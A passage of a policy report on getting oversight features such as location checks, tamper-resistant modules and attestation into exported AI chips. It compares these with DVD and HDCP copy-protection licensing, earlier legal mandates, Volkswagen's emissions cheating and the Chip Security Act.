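- Three independent laboratories each get 20 modules, six months and $1 million. None may extract a key, or use the AI chip without the secure processor's control.
- Anyone else who manages either within the same period gets $2 million, and the module fails.
- The module slows the chip by no more than 1% on a set of standard AI tasks.
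- False alarms destroy no more than one chip in 10,000 each year.

The last part matters because the module destroys an expensive chip when it detects tampering. Even at the permitted rate, the governments would lose about 20 of their 200,000 chips a year, a loss of $600,000. A rate of one in 100 would cost them $60 million a year, and no private buyer would accept it. The governments could also hold back part of the price for two years and keep it if somebody defeats the module in that time.

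As with the vaccine, the contract could cap the price for later customers at, say, $300. But the designer in the worked example sells about 2 million chips a year abroad at $30,000 each. Fitting all of them with the module would cost it $600 million a year, more than 40% of what it hopes to gain from a lower risk of export limits. So the commitment could get the module made without giving the designer enough reason to use it widely. An easier export licence for chips with the module could provide the remaining incentive.

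The order would matter little to Nvidia, whose data-centre business takes in $280 million in less than six hours. An outside supplier could not easily do the job alone, because the self-destruct fuses have to be inside the AI chip. The most likely bidder is a smaller chip designer, for which 200,000 guaranteed sales would be significant. The UK plans to spend another £250 million on specialised chips after its first award, and in that round it could pay more for chips that pass a tamper test.

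## Using patents, shared designs and licence contracts

A licence contract can spread an oversight feature across a whole industry without public money, whereas a government purchase puts the feature only in the chips that the government buys. A company that needs somebody else's technology has to accept the owner's conditions. If one condition is to build in a control, every product that uses the technology must include it. People who work on copy protection call the essential technology "hook IP".

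### The DVD licence

Matsushita and Toshiba developed the Content Scramble System (CSS) in 1996 to encrypt films on DVDs. A player needed secret keys to decrypt the films, and its maker could get them only with a licence. Hardly anyone would buy a player that could not show the studios' films, so makers signed the licence.

The non-profit DVD Copy Control Association took over the licensing in 1999. The United States District Court for the Northern District of California found in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc* (2009) that more than 300 companies had licences by then. Applicants could not negotiate the terms and saw the technical specifications only after signing. Film studios had five of the association's 12 board seats, electronics makers and computer companies had three each, and one seat was open.

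The DVD Copy Control Association's *CSS License Agreement* charged no royalties, only an administration fee. In return, makers had to accept rules that covered more than decrypting films. One rule, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Standard Resolution Outputs Clause in Contracts*, required players to add copy-control signals to their analogue outputs, which interfered with videotape recording. Players also had to refuse discs from other sales regions. Buyers didn't want these restrictions, but they wanted the films, and the studios sold $12.5 billion worth of DVDs in 2007.

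### The HDCP licence

Intel developed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) to encrypt video between a player and a screen, so that nobody can copy it from the cable. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) has two sets of rules. One set, the compliance rules, covers what a product may do. For example, a television may not copy the decrypted video, and a device that passes the video on must encrypt it again.

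The robustness rules set how hard the protection must be to defeat. A product may not have a switch or a cuttable wire that lets its owner disable the protection. The protection has to withstand soldering irons and software debuggers, and it should be difficult to defeat even with professional equipment for taking chips apart. Makers test their own products. If a maker learns of a new attack that would defeat its design, it has 18 months to stop shipping that design.

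These rules would be too weak for AI chips. A smuggler can afford professional equipment, and a designer could sell most of a chip generation in 18 months. The penalties are also too small. A maker that breaks either set of rules owes its profits on the faulty products, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $8 million. At $31,000 a chip and Nvidia's 74.8% margin, $8 million is the gross profit on about 350 AI chips.

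A clause in the maker's licence contract lets film studios go to court to stop the sale of a faulty product, even though they are not parties to the contract. The clause would be worth copying in licences for oversight features, because the licensor might not want to sue its own customers. The contract could let a government or a rival designer sue instead.

The licensor can also revoke a device's keys if somebody has copied or leaked them. New films then carry a list of revoked devices, and players can refuse to send video to any device on it. The licensor may revoke keys if the US National Security Agency requires it, and foreign buyers of AI chips would certainly notice a similar clause in a chip licence.

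### How the keys became public

In October 1999 a program called DeCSS appeared online that could decrypt DVDs. Hoy, the association's president, told a California court in *Reply Decl. of John J. Hoy* (2000) how he had traced the breach to one licensee, Xing, which made player software. DeCSS no longer produced a playable film when he disabled Xing's key, but it worked when he disabled every key except Xing's.

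The association might have recovered by leaving Xing's key off new discs. But later that month a programmer, Frank Stevenson, published an attack that could derive all 400 or so player keys from just one of them in 5 to 10 minutes on an ordinary PC. Two days later he described a method that needed no player keys. CSS used 40-bit keys, which Hoy blamed on the export limits of the time.

HDCP failed in a similar way. Each device had 40 secret numbers and a public identifier that selected 20 of the 40 positions. To agree on a key, two devices each added up their own secret numbers at the positions selected by the other's identifier. The two sums matched because all the secret numbers came from one master table. In 2001, researchers showed that because the system used only addition, anyone with the secret numbers from about 40 devices could work out the whole table.

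Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* reports that the master key appeared online in September 2010 and that Intel soon confirmed it was real. Anyone could now create valid keys for new devices, and with about 138 billion possible identifiers, revoking them one by one was hopeless. (Later versions of HDCP use a different key system.)

The HDCP leak still did less damage than DeCSS. An article quoted in *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) explains that CSS could run in software, whereas HDCP needed custom hardware. TechSpot reported that Intel told CNET several hundred licensees would keep using HDCP and that Intel could sue anyone who sold a device based on the leak.

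Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, considers oversight features for AI chips "conceptually very similar" to this kind of copy protection. He argues that the cost of defeating them should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. Attestation does better than CSS here if every chip has its own independent private key, because extracting one key doesn't reveal the others. But a flaw in firmware that all the chips share would be as useful to a smuggler as Stevenson's attack was to film copiers. The designer's firmware-signing key is the closest equivalent to HDCP's master table.

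### The law behind the licence

A contract binds only those who sign it, so the studios also needed a law that bound everyone else. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) bans bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and selling tools to do so.

Two disputes with licensees show how much the DMCA adds to a licence contract. In September 2008 RealNetworks, which had paid about $30,000 for its CSS licence, launched software that saved DVDs to a computer's hard drive. The studios sued under both the DMCA and the contract, and a judge halted sales within days. The DVD Copy Control Association's case against Kaleidescape, whose home servers also stored copies of DVDs, relied on the contract alone. It began in 2004 and took ten years to settle (*Judge Approves Agreement Ending Litigation with Kaleidescape*, 2014), far longer than an AI chip would take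 to become obsolete.

The DMCA would probably not help much with AI chips, because a location check enforces export rules rather than protecting a copyrighted work. A chip designer could argue that the check also controls access to copyrighted firmware, but in 2004 US appeals courts rejected similar arguments from makers of garage-door openers and printers. The law is also hard to enforce against a smuggler in Shenzhen.

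The broadcast flag had to rely on regulation because it lacked a licensing hook. American television stations broadcast digital programmes unencrypted, so makers could build receivers without signing a licence to get decryption keys. In 2003 the FCC, the US communications regulator, ordered makers to build receivers that obeyed the flag, a marker in the signal that limited redistribution. It later reviewed the licence terms of the copy-protection technologies it approved, including their rules on patents, revocation and robustness. A federal appeals court struck down the order in May 2005, two months before it was due to take effect, ruling that Congress had let the FCC regulate how devices receive broadcasts, but not what they do with programmes afterwards.

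The BBC later solved the same problem by creating a hook. It compressed the programme guide for high-definition broadcasts and offered the decompression tables free to makers that built in copy controls. The British regulator approved this in 2010. The essential technology can therefore be quite trivial, as long as customers expect a product to have it.

### A control that central banks gave away

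A group of central banks took the opposite approach to counterfeiting. They paid for software that recognises banknotes and supplied it free to makers of printers, scanners and image software, who could choose whether to adopt it.

Adobe put the detector into Photoshop CS in 2003 without telling customers. Users discovered it when the program would not open pictures of banknotes, and they posted many complaints about censorship on Adobe's message boards. Adobe explained that the banks had asked it to keep quiet. The banks said the software could not track anyone, but they kept its workings secret, so users could not check this claim.

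The complaints did Photoshop little harm, because few customers need to edit pictures of money. Counterfeiters could still use older versions or free programs that lacked the detector. A voluntary control like this mostly stops casual offenders, such as people with a home printer, and is much less useful against organised smugglers.

A free location check would help smaller chip designers more than Nvidia, which already has one and could easily afford the engineering. The government would have to publish the code, though, because foreign buyers would suspect a secret module of containing a backdoor like the Clipper chip's.

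### Who could be the licensor for AI chips

A licensor needs a technology that chip designers cannot do without, a reason to demand oversight features, and terms that competition authorities will accept. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Possible licensor | Legal power | Motive | Competition-law risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, which licenses processor designs | Medium | Low | High |
| Standards bodies for memory and chip-to-chip links | Medium | Low | Low if the terms are open to all |
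| TSMC, the main fabricator | High | Low, unless a government holds it responsible | High |
| Nvidia, over users of its own chips | High | Medium | Medium |
| Nvidia, over rivals that use its links | Medium | Medium | Very high |

Arm's designs are common in the main processors of AI servers, including Nvidia's, but Nvidia designs the computing cores of its AI chips itself. An owner could avoid a check built into an Arm processor by moving the AI chips to a server with an Intel processor. Competition authorities also watch Arm closely. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, partly because Nvidia could have used Arm's licences against rivals.

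Nearly all advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which follows a standard from an industry body called JEDEC. Its members promise to license patents essential to the standard on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, so a patent owner would struggle to make an unrelated location check a condition of the licence. The members could vote to add a security feature to the standard, but many of them sell chips or memory and would bear the cost.

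TSMC could refuse to make chips that lack the feature, but it has no commercial reason to do that to its best customers, and some might move to Samsung or Intel. Government could give it a reason, since a BIS rule of January 2025 already makes fabricators check who is behind the advanced chips they produce. Even then, TSMC could confirm only that a chip contains a security circuit, because the designer can change the firmware that uses the circuit after the chip leaves the factory.

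Nvidia is best placed to set conditions through a licence because its customers need its drivers and CUDA. Since 2017, the licence for its gaming-card drivers has prohibited most uses in data centres. Nvidia could add a term that requires location checks. Honest companies would mostly comply, but smugglers, who already break export law, would ignore it. Stopping them would require offline licensing. Nvidia might also drop the term if it no longer suited the company, as it dropped the mining limiter.

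Nvidia also licenses NVLink, its fast link between chips, to other companies. Amazon said in December 2025 that its Trainium4 chip would support it. Nvidia could in principle make oversight features a condition of that licence, but a dominant company that dictates the design of a rival's chip risks an antitrust case. A government that wanted these features would do better to ask all chip makers for the same ones.

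None of these companies both wants the control and owns something that every customer wants, as the film studios did. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI may come closest, because they want to protect their models from theft and many cloud companies want to offer those models. A developer could license its model only to data centres whose chips attest to their identity and location, which would give cloud companies a commercial reason to buy such chips. This would not stop smugglers who train their own models or run free Chinese ones, because they need nothing from these developers.

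### Caliptra, a free shared block

A free design can spread a feature without anyone having to demand it. Caliptra is an open design for a "root of trust", the part of a chip that checks everything else. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, where buyers of data-centre hardware also set joint requirements. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, publishes the code.

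The block has a small processor, start-up code that nobody can alter, and circuits for cryptography. When the chip starts, Caliptra derives a signing key from a secret unique to that chip and a fingerprint of the firmware about to run. Changing the firmware changes the key, so an outsider who checks the chip's signature will notice. This provides the attestation that a location check or a meter needs.

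Sharing the design saves each company the cost of developing its own, but reducing foreign customers' suspicion is probably worth more. In the worked example, the designer earns $42 billion a year on foreign sales. If an open design prevented the loss of 0.25% of those sales, the designer would keep $105 million a year, about twice the $50 million engineering cost.

Buyers can read the published design, but they can't easily confirm that a given chip matches it. A flaw in the shared block could also affect several companies' chips at once, the kind of general break Rohlf warns about. Caliptra's licence lets anyone use the design for any purpose, so its backers cannot make other oversight features a condition of use, and a designer may take the attestation and leave out the location check.

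Few AI chips in service can contain Caliptra yet. Nvidia launched the H100 before the project was public, and had already designed the next generation, Blackwell, when the first full version of Caliptra came out in 2024. AMD has said it plans to include Caliptra in products from 2026. Officials who want to rely on Caliptra should ask each designer which chips have it and which version they use.

### Patents on the features themselves

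A company that patents a good oversight feature could make it harder for rivals to adopt. If BIS gave easier export licences only to chips with a certified location check, a designer that owned the patent on the best method could refuse to license it to rivals and keep the easier exports for itself. If it instead charged a royalty of $50 a chip, a rival such as the designer in the worked example would pay $100 million a year on its 2 million foreign sales, twice what it spent on engineering.

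The usual remedy is a promise to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The patent owner may charge, but it must license everyone who meets the standard and not favour some over others. Companies often disagree about what is "reasonable", so a free licence or a fixed maximum royalty would be safer for a feature that a government effectively requires.

Under Digital Content Protection's simpler arrangement, every company that takes an HDCP licence promises not to sue the others over patents that the specification makes unavoidable, and it loses the same protection against any company it sues. But the promise excludes patents on tamper resistance and semiconductors. For AI chips, those are likely to be the most valuable patents, because the feature has to withstand tampering by the chip's owner. A licence for oversight features would need to include them.

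Companies should also have to disclose relevant patents before anyone adopts a standard. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission found that the memory company Rambus had hidden its patent plans from JEDEC, which was writing memory standards. A court overturned the decision in 2008, so putting the duty in a contract is safer than relying on competition law afterwards. Designers that want to pool their patents can ask the US Justice Department to review the plan in advance, as two groups of DVD companies did in the late 1990s.

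Burga's certification proposal would reduce the problem because BIS would not require any particular method. When the government funds the research, it can make free licensing a condition of the grant.

### Trade secrets

Verification may also expose information that companies want to keep secret. Chip designers fear that inspectors or published code will help competitors copy their chips, and their customers fear that oversight features will reveal what they are training and how. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even the fear of leaks could make AI developers race harder, because a developer that expects to lose its lead has less time for safety work.

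The designer's problem is easier to solve. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing only how the mechanism works. A separate security block such as Caliptra makes this practical, because outsiders can study it without seeing the computing cores. The feature should also stay secure even when everyone knows how it works, so that only the keys need to be secret. CSS did not meet this test, although its licence normally limited the keys to three employees for each type of product.

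Some parts of the design will still need a confidential inspection. Under the HDCP licence, a studio that suspects a product's copy protection is too weak can ask for a review by an independent expert, who signs a non-disclosure agreement. The studio pays for the review and can ask only once per model, unless the maker revises that model. But the maker can refuse, and nobody may hold the refusal against it. A licence for oversight features should make the review compulsory, because the designers with the weakest features have the most reason to refuse.

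Chips protect customers best by sending out as little information as possible. A regulator that wants to know whether a training run passed 10^25 operations does not need the exact total, so the chips could send a signed yes or no instead. The owner could see each message before the chips send it, which would reassure honest customers. As with location records, a missing message would count as a failed check.

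A regulator might want to test a model for dangerous abilities without showing the developer the test questions in advance. Both sides could put their material into a protected part of the chip, as in confidential computing, and receive only the result. CNAS sees this as a way to verify how a chip is used without secret surveillance or theft of intellectual property. But the extra encryption can slow the chip down, and O'Gara and colleagues note that existing protected areas have had flaws that leak data. They suggest a simple meter with a separate security chip may sometimes be enough.

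A licence contract can limit how companies use the information an oversight feature collects. The HDCP licence forbids makers to use a device's keys to identify a person or to collect information about the device. A location check has to collect some information about the chip, but its licence could forbid the designer to use the records for any other purpose, such as estimating how fast a customer is growing before negotiating the price of its next order.

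## Requiring the feature by law

A legal mandate binds every chip designer at once, and designers cannot turn it down as they could an easier export licence, a government purchase order or a free design. In the invented example of two rivals, A loses money if it adopts the feature alone, while each company gains $930 million if both adopt it. If the law requires the feature, neither has to guess what the other will do. A mandate works even in the prisoner's dilemma, where no promise between the companies would last.

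The $930 million depends on the feature making new export limits less likely. If it doesn't, each designer still loses $420 million of profit on foreign sales and spends $50 million on engineering, so the mandate costs it $470 million. Congress can impose that cost, but designers will have more reason to lobby against the law.

A mandate can also lock in a poor design. If a law named one method of timing a chip's replies, designers would have to keep using it even after smugglers learned to beat it. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by specifying the result and letting designers choose the method.

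Companies also have little reason to do more than the law requires. In the example with $3 billion of diverted sales, a location check that stops half of them costs the designer $1.05 billion a year in profit, while one that stops a tenth costs $210 million. If both checks satisfy the law, the designer earns $840 million a year more with the weaker one.

Foreign rivals are a smaller problem for now. Epoch AI estimates that American companies designed about 97% of the AI computing power that the major designers shipped in spring 2026. But a US mandate cannot bind Huawei, which would gain from the mandate once it had spare chips to export.

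### How the Chip Security Act reached the defence bill

The Chip Security Act is the main proposal for such a mandate. In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the House bill on 15 May, and it covered location but not start-up, according to Reuters (2025).

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and one of the sponsors, drafted a version for that year's defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* began by declaring that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide. Congress did not enact it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March 2026, and Huizenga offered another revision in June as an amendment to the next defence bill.

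The House seems to have passed its defence bill in July without the amendment. The only Huizenga entry in the relevant part of House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments, concerns defence technology for Australia and the UK. In the Senate, the three chip bills were due to go into the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. But MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the Senate had just failed, by 50 votes to 46, to open debate on the bill. Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to overall funding.

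The scandal over Huang revived the chip bills in November. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries promised to work for them, but the Trump administration had not endorsed them. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott became the last negotiator to approve including them in the defense bill.

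By 4 December the negotiators had not published the final wording. Eastland reports that the bills had changed little and that the Chip Security Act would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits the June text. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed one every year for at least half a century.

### What the June 2026 text requires

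The June text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), leaves the details to the Commerce Department and gives it a timetable.

| Step | Deadline | Date if the bill becomes law in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessments of stronger mechanisms | 2 years, then yearly for three years | December 2028 to December 2031 |
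| Any rule requiring the stronger mechanisms | 2 years after each assessment | December 2030 to December 2033 |

The 180-day deadline that the industry attacked was in the original bill. A year is twice the six months that IAPS thought a software scheme might need.

The rule would cover export-controlled AI chips for data centres, and computers containing them. It would exclude ordinary processors, network switches and any chip inside the United States. It would apply when somebody exports a chip, sends it on to another country or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already in a Malaysian data centre would need no check until it moved or changed hands.

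**Which mechanisms.** Each chip would need a "chip security mechanism", which does not have to be an oversight feature. Commerce could accept regular on-site audits, location verification by ping, or any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a forbidden country. It could also accept regular declarations from an American company that keeps continuous control of its chips, so Amazon or Microsoft might need no new technology. (The bill calls these declarations "attestations", but they are statements by a company, not signed messages from a chip.) Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, such as pings for small cloud companies in Southeast Asia and declarations for large American ones.

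**How strong the check must be.** The check must allow "reliable verification" using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The March version required this "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it only to the extent that Commerce recommends in its own report to Congress, so a cautious report in July 2027 would lead to a weak rule in December.

**What companies might have to report.** The June text of the bill says the final rule "may" require chip makers to notify the government of suspected diversion, although Reuters' summary in The Standard says the bill requires it. If the rule includes this duty, a company would have to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stopped responding would then count as a failure. Without the duty, a company could find that chips were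 missing and not tell the government.

The text states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip, but it does not forbid Commerce to require them. Another clause preserves Commerce's other export-control powers, and the stronger mechanisms of the later stage may include hardware.

The text requires companies that design chips to provide a mechanism, not those that only fabricate them, so TSMC would be exempt from that duty. But Commerce could keep a register of each chip's location and user, and demand information for it from anyone involved in making or selling the chip. Breaking the rule would count as an export-control violation, with a civil fine of up to twice the value of the sale.

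The Commerce Department must assess foreign competition every year. It may waive any requirement, but only if it finds that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its existing powers have not dealt with a large supply of foreign chips not covered by the rule. A fall in Nvidia's orders would not be enough by itself. The department would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

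Under the bill, Commerce must "develop incentives" for the whole industry to adopt the mechanisms and recommend whether chips that have them should face looser export rules, but it doesn't have to offer any of these rewards. The bill also extends BIS's usual exemption from administrative law, so companies would find it hard to challenge the final rule in court, even though Commerce must take public comments on it.

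### Arguments over the mandate

The bill's Senate sponsors argue that it would help exports, because better ways to stop diversion would let American companies "open new markets", as they put it in a March 2026 letter published by Senator Cotton's office. That is the gain that makes a feature worthwhile under the profit rule. But the bill only asks Commerce for recommendations on looser export rules, so a designer cannot count on new markets.

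The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that a check need not be perfect if it makes smuggling harder and more expensive. That argument is sound, but the article's comparison with tracking pizzas and Ubers is misleading because someone who orders a pizza, unlike a smuggler, wants to be found.

The trade associations demand proof at global scale before any mandate. That demand is hard to meet because only widespread use could provide the proof, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls a Catch-22. Commerce could avoid this problem by starting with one region, since the June text allows the rules to vary.

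Other opponents object to putting the mandate in the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants that bill passed without measures that might harm the chip industry. Attaching the mandate does limit debate. According to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, this year's bill includes a pay rise for the armed forces, so a member who dislikes the chip provisions could not vote against them without also voting against the pay rise.

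Some critics think the mandate is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, because the smuggler in the Malaysian case shipped the chips to China only after showing them to inspectors. Commerce could fix this in its rule without new legislation. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, though Commerce is free to finish early.

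### Foster's plan for operating licences

Infobae points out that if the Chip Security Act passes, BIS may learn that a chip is in the wrong country but will have no way to switch it off. Foster plans a 2027 bill that would require an operating licence for each advanced chip, the part of his original plan that the 2025 bill left out.

Foster will be in the majority party from January, and he says the Nvidia scandal has increased his colleagues' support for location checks. But licensing is much harder to require, because the hardened version could take years to develop and buyers are likely to resist it. A one-year deadline like the Chip Security Act's would force designers to ship the weaker firmware version, which a smuggler could spend years attacking.

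### Catalytic converters

Congress has required unfinished technology before. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 told carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in exhaust by 90% by the 1975 model year. The law let carmakers choose how to meet the limits. Most chose the catalytic converter, which uses precious metals to turn these gases into carbon dioxide and water. Honda showed that it could meet the limits by redesigning the engine instead.

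The carmakers said they could not meet the deadline. Ernest Starkman, a vice president of General Motors, warned that fitting converters to every 1975 model might stop all of the company's production. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to delay the deadline, but a federal appeals court told it to reconsider. In 1973 the agency granted an extra year, with temporary limits about four times as high as those in the law.

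Even the looser limits led carmakers to put converters in about 85% of new cars sold in the United States in 1975, including nearly all of General Motors' cars, and production did not stop. The equipment added roughly $100 to $200 to a car that cost about $5,000. Because the converter cleaned the exhaust, engineers could retune engines for efficiency, and General Motors reported a 28% improvement in fuel economy in one year. The original limits took effect in 1980 and 1981.

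The car industry was therefore wrong to predict disaster, but right that it could not meet the full limits on time. Congress could not shut the industry down, so it had little choice but to wait. The Commerce Department would be in much the same position if Nvidia's location checks were not ready in December 2027.

The mandate also covered imported cars, so Ford could not lose customers to a Toyota without emission controls. A chip mandate does not protect chip makers in this way abroad, where customers can legally buy from Huawei.

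Owners also interfered with the converter. Leaded petrol ruins the catalyst but was cheaper than unleaded, and surveys in the early 1980s found that more than a tenth of cars built for unleaded petrol had run on leaded. Regulators had foreseen this and required narrower fuel inlets, but some drivers widened them.

### Locating emergency calls

The mobile industry was too optimistic about locating phones. In 1996 the FCC ordered carriers to locate people who called 911, the US emergency number, to within 125 metres in about two-thirds of cases by October 2001. The carriers' own trade group had agreed on that deadline with the emergency services.

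The FCC had expected carriers to calculate a phone's position from their networks. In 1999 it also allowed them to put GPS in the phones, with a tighter accuracy standard. Requiring the original approach would have excluded the technology that most phones now use. The carriers still weren't ready in 2001, and the FCC gave the six largest more time. Those using GPS had until the end of 2005 to get suitable phones to 95% of their customers. Three missed that date and paid fines of about $3 million in total, too little to matter much to a large carrier.

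A 2003 estimate put the cost of finishing the system at roughly $8 billion over five years, or about $10 a year for each mobile subscriber. Much of the spending had to come from local emergency call centres, which needed new equipment to receive the locations. The FCC had no power over their budgets. By October 2003 only about 18% of the centres could receive precise locations, which left many carriers with no centre to send them to.

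The system became far more useful as the call centres caught up, and people also wanted GPS for maps and taxis. A chip mandate could fail early in the same way if Congress required designers to send location reports but did not fund BIS staff to read them.

### The V-chip

Manufacturers added the V-chip to televisions on time and at low cost, but it achieved little. In 1996 Congress required new televisions with screens of 13 inches or more to include the technology, which lets parents block programmes by their rating. The FCC set the final deadline at January 2000. The device cost a few dollars at most, because televisions already had circuits for reading subtitles from the broadcast signal, and broadcasters sent the ratings in the same part of that signal.

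Broadcasters had warned of censorship and lost advertising, and they threatened to sue. But they created a rating system themselves and did not lose much advertising afterward.

Few parents used the V-chip. In a 2001 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research group, more than half of the parents who owned a television with a V-chip did not know they had one. By 2004, 15% of all parents had used it, and by 2007, 16% had. To use it, parents had to find the function in a menu, learn the ratings and set a password. Some saw no need for it because they already supervised what their children watched.

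Commerce should count the chips that respond to location checks and the failed checks that someone follows up. Counting the chips with location software installed would be misleading, just as counting the televisions with a V-chip would have made the V-chip law look like a complete success.

### When to require a feature and when to reward it

A mandate works best when the technology exists, the cost is low and the law covers every serious supplier. Someone must also have the duty and the money to use the result. Ping-based location verification exists and costs little, and a law requiring it would currently cover nearly every serious supplier. Most other oversight features are not ready to be required.

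| Feature | State of the technology | Best lever now |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Keys already in advanced chips | Mandate, as part of the location check |
| Ping-based location verification | Works in software | Mandate for exported chips |
| Tamper-resistant module | In development | Purchase commitment, then easier licences |
| Usage metering on the chip | No working prototype | Research grants, then a reward |
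| Adjustable bandwidth limit | Probably needs new chip designs | Reward for designers that build it |
| Offline licensing | Early firmware version possible | Research and small trials |

A government can require the easier feature now and reward the harder one until it is ready. For example, every exported chip might need a location check from December 2027, while companies could export more chips without a licence if those chips also resisted physical tampering. Congress could require tamper resistance in all new designs once the hardware had been shown to work.

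The later mandate would make the reward more credible. A designer may not start four years of hardware work if the government could scrap the export exemption before the work is done. But if the law also sets a date for requiring the hardware, the designer will need it even if the exemption is scrapped.

This plan could backfire if designers delayed the hardware to avoid proving that a mandate was feasible. Congress could reduce that temptation by letting early adopters keep their easier licences for, say, five years after the mandate began. It could also hold off on the mandate until two competing designers had sold certified chips for two years, so that the law did not force the whole industry to license one company's patent.

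The June text already has much of this structure, with a basic requirement in the first year, stronger mechanisms later and incentives for both. Its main gap is that Commerce can require the stronger mechanisms without offering the incentives. Congress could close the gap by making Commerce offer easier licences for at least two years before it requires any feature that needs new silicon.

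## Making sure the feature works once it ships

A law or an export exemption can get an oversight feature into a chip, but the designer still writes the firmware and decides what to do with the feature's reports. A reluctant designer has reason to ship the weakest location check that meets the requirements, since a stronger one would stop more of its diverted sales. It also has reason not to investigate closely when a chip stops reporting.

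### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. Its engineers realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, so they decided to cheat on the official test, which ran a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's software recognised the sequence and ran the emission controls properly until the test ended. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

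Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. In 2014 it improved the cheat with a software update that recognised tests by the angle of the steering wheel. It told regulators that the update was meant to fix durability and emissions problems.

The official test could not expose any of this. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published on-road emissions measurements that were much worse than the laboratory results. Volkswagen then gave regulators false technical explanations for more than 18 months.

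The incentive failed because permission to sell a car depended on a single predictable test. A car rigged to pass got the same permission as a clean one, and few people measured emissions outside that test.

A chip designer could get a similar result less crudely by sending the laboratory a chip with strict settings, then loosening them in a later update. Attestation would reveal the change, but only if somebody compares the chip's firmware with the version that passed. In Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's own service makes this comparison daily, using reference values that NVIDIA produces. A regulator would need its own copy of the values for the certified version.

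### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's A800 fully complied with the October 2022 export controls, which exempted a chip if its links to other chips ran below 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 ran at 600, so Nvidia cut the speed to 400 for the A800 and left the other main specifications virtually unchanged, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. Nvidia said customers could not reprogram the chip to go faster. It designed the H800 around the same limit.

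CSET stresses that this was legal. But BIS concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted, and it dropped the link-speed test in October 2023. On 23 October, the government told Nvidia that the new controls applied to its chips immediately, more than three weeks early, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). By then Nvidia had been free to sell the chips to China for about a year.

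Here BIS chose the wrong target. It wanted to limit the training of advanced AI, but it rewarded a slower link, and Nvidia supplied one. A badly chosen target for an oversight feature would fail in the same way. Suppose a rule required 90% of exported chips to respond to location checks. Of the 2 million chips that the hypothetical designer sells abroad each year, 200,000 could fail to respond without breaking the rule, which is more than CNAS's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024. The rule should instead require the designer to account for every chip that does not respond.

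### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, introduced geofencing in 2013 to keep its drones away from places such as airports. On 13 January 2025 it replaced the enforced no-fly zones in its US consumer and business drones with warnings that pilots can ignore. It had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

DJI (2025) argued that the feature dated from a time when drone rules were sparse. Aviation authorities now publish their own maps, and drones broadcast an identity signal called Remote ID that helps police find offenders. DJI also said the pilot was ultimately responsible. These are reasonable points, but a warning does not stop a careless pilot, and the owner of a drone under 250 grams can turn Remote ID off. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that one of these light drones had damaged a firefighting aircraft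 over Los Angeles the previous week. The change cannot have caused that collision, but it shows how much harm a small drone can do.

DJI had no lasting incentive to keep the block. Its customers put up with the restriction while most of the benefit went to other people, and no American law required the block. In 2015 a Senate bill would have required geofencing in every drone sold in the United States. The bill stalled, and Leswing (2015) suggested that this might not matter because the industry seemed willing to deal with the problem on its own. Ten years later, DJI could withdraw the feature through an app update without breaking any rule.

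Nvidia's requirement that neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence is also just company policy. A certificate or law could prevent a similar withdrawal by requiring the designer to support the feature for as long as the chips are in service.

### The advantage of not knowing

A designer can also keep the feature working but avoid looking at its results, which makes the company harder to punish. According to Lawfare, exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that the company knew about the violation.

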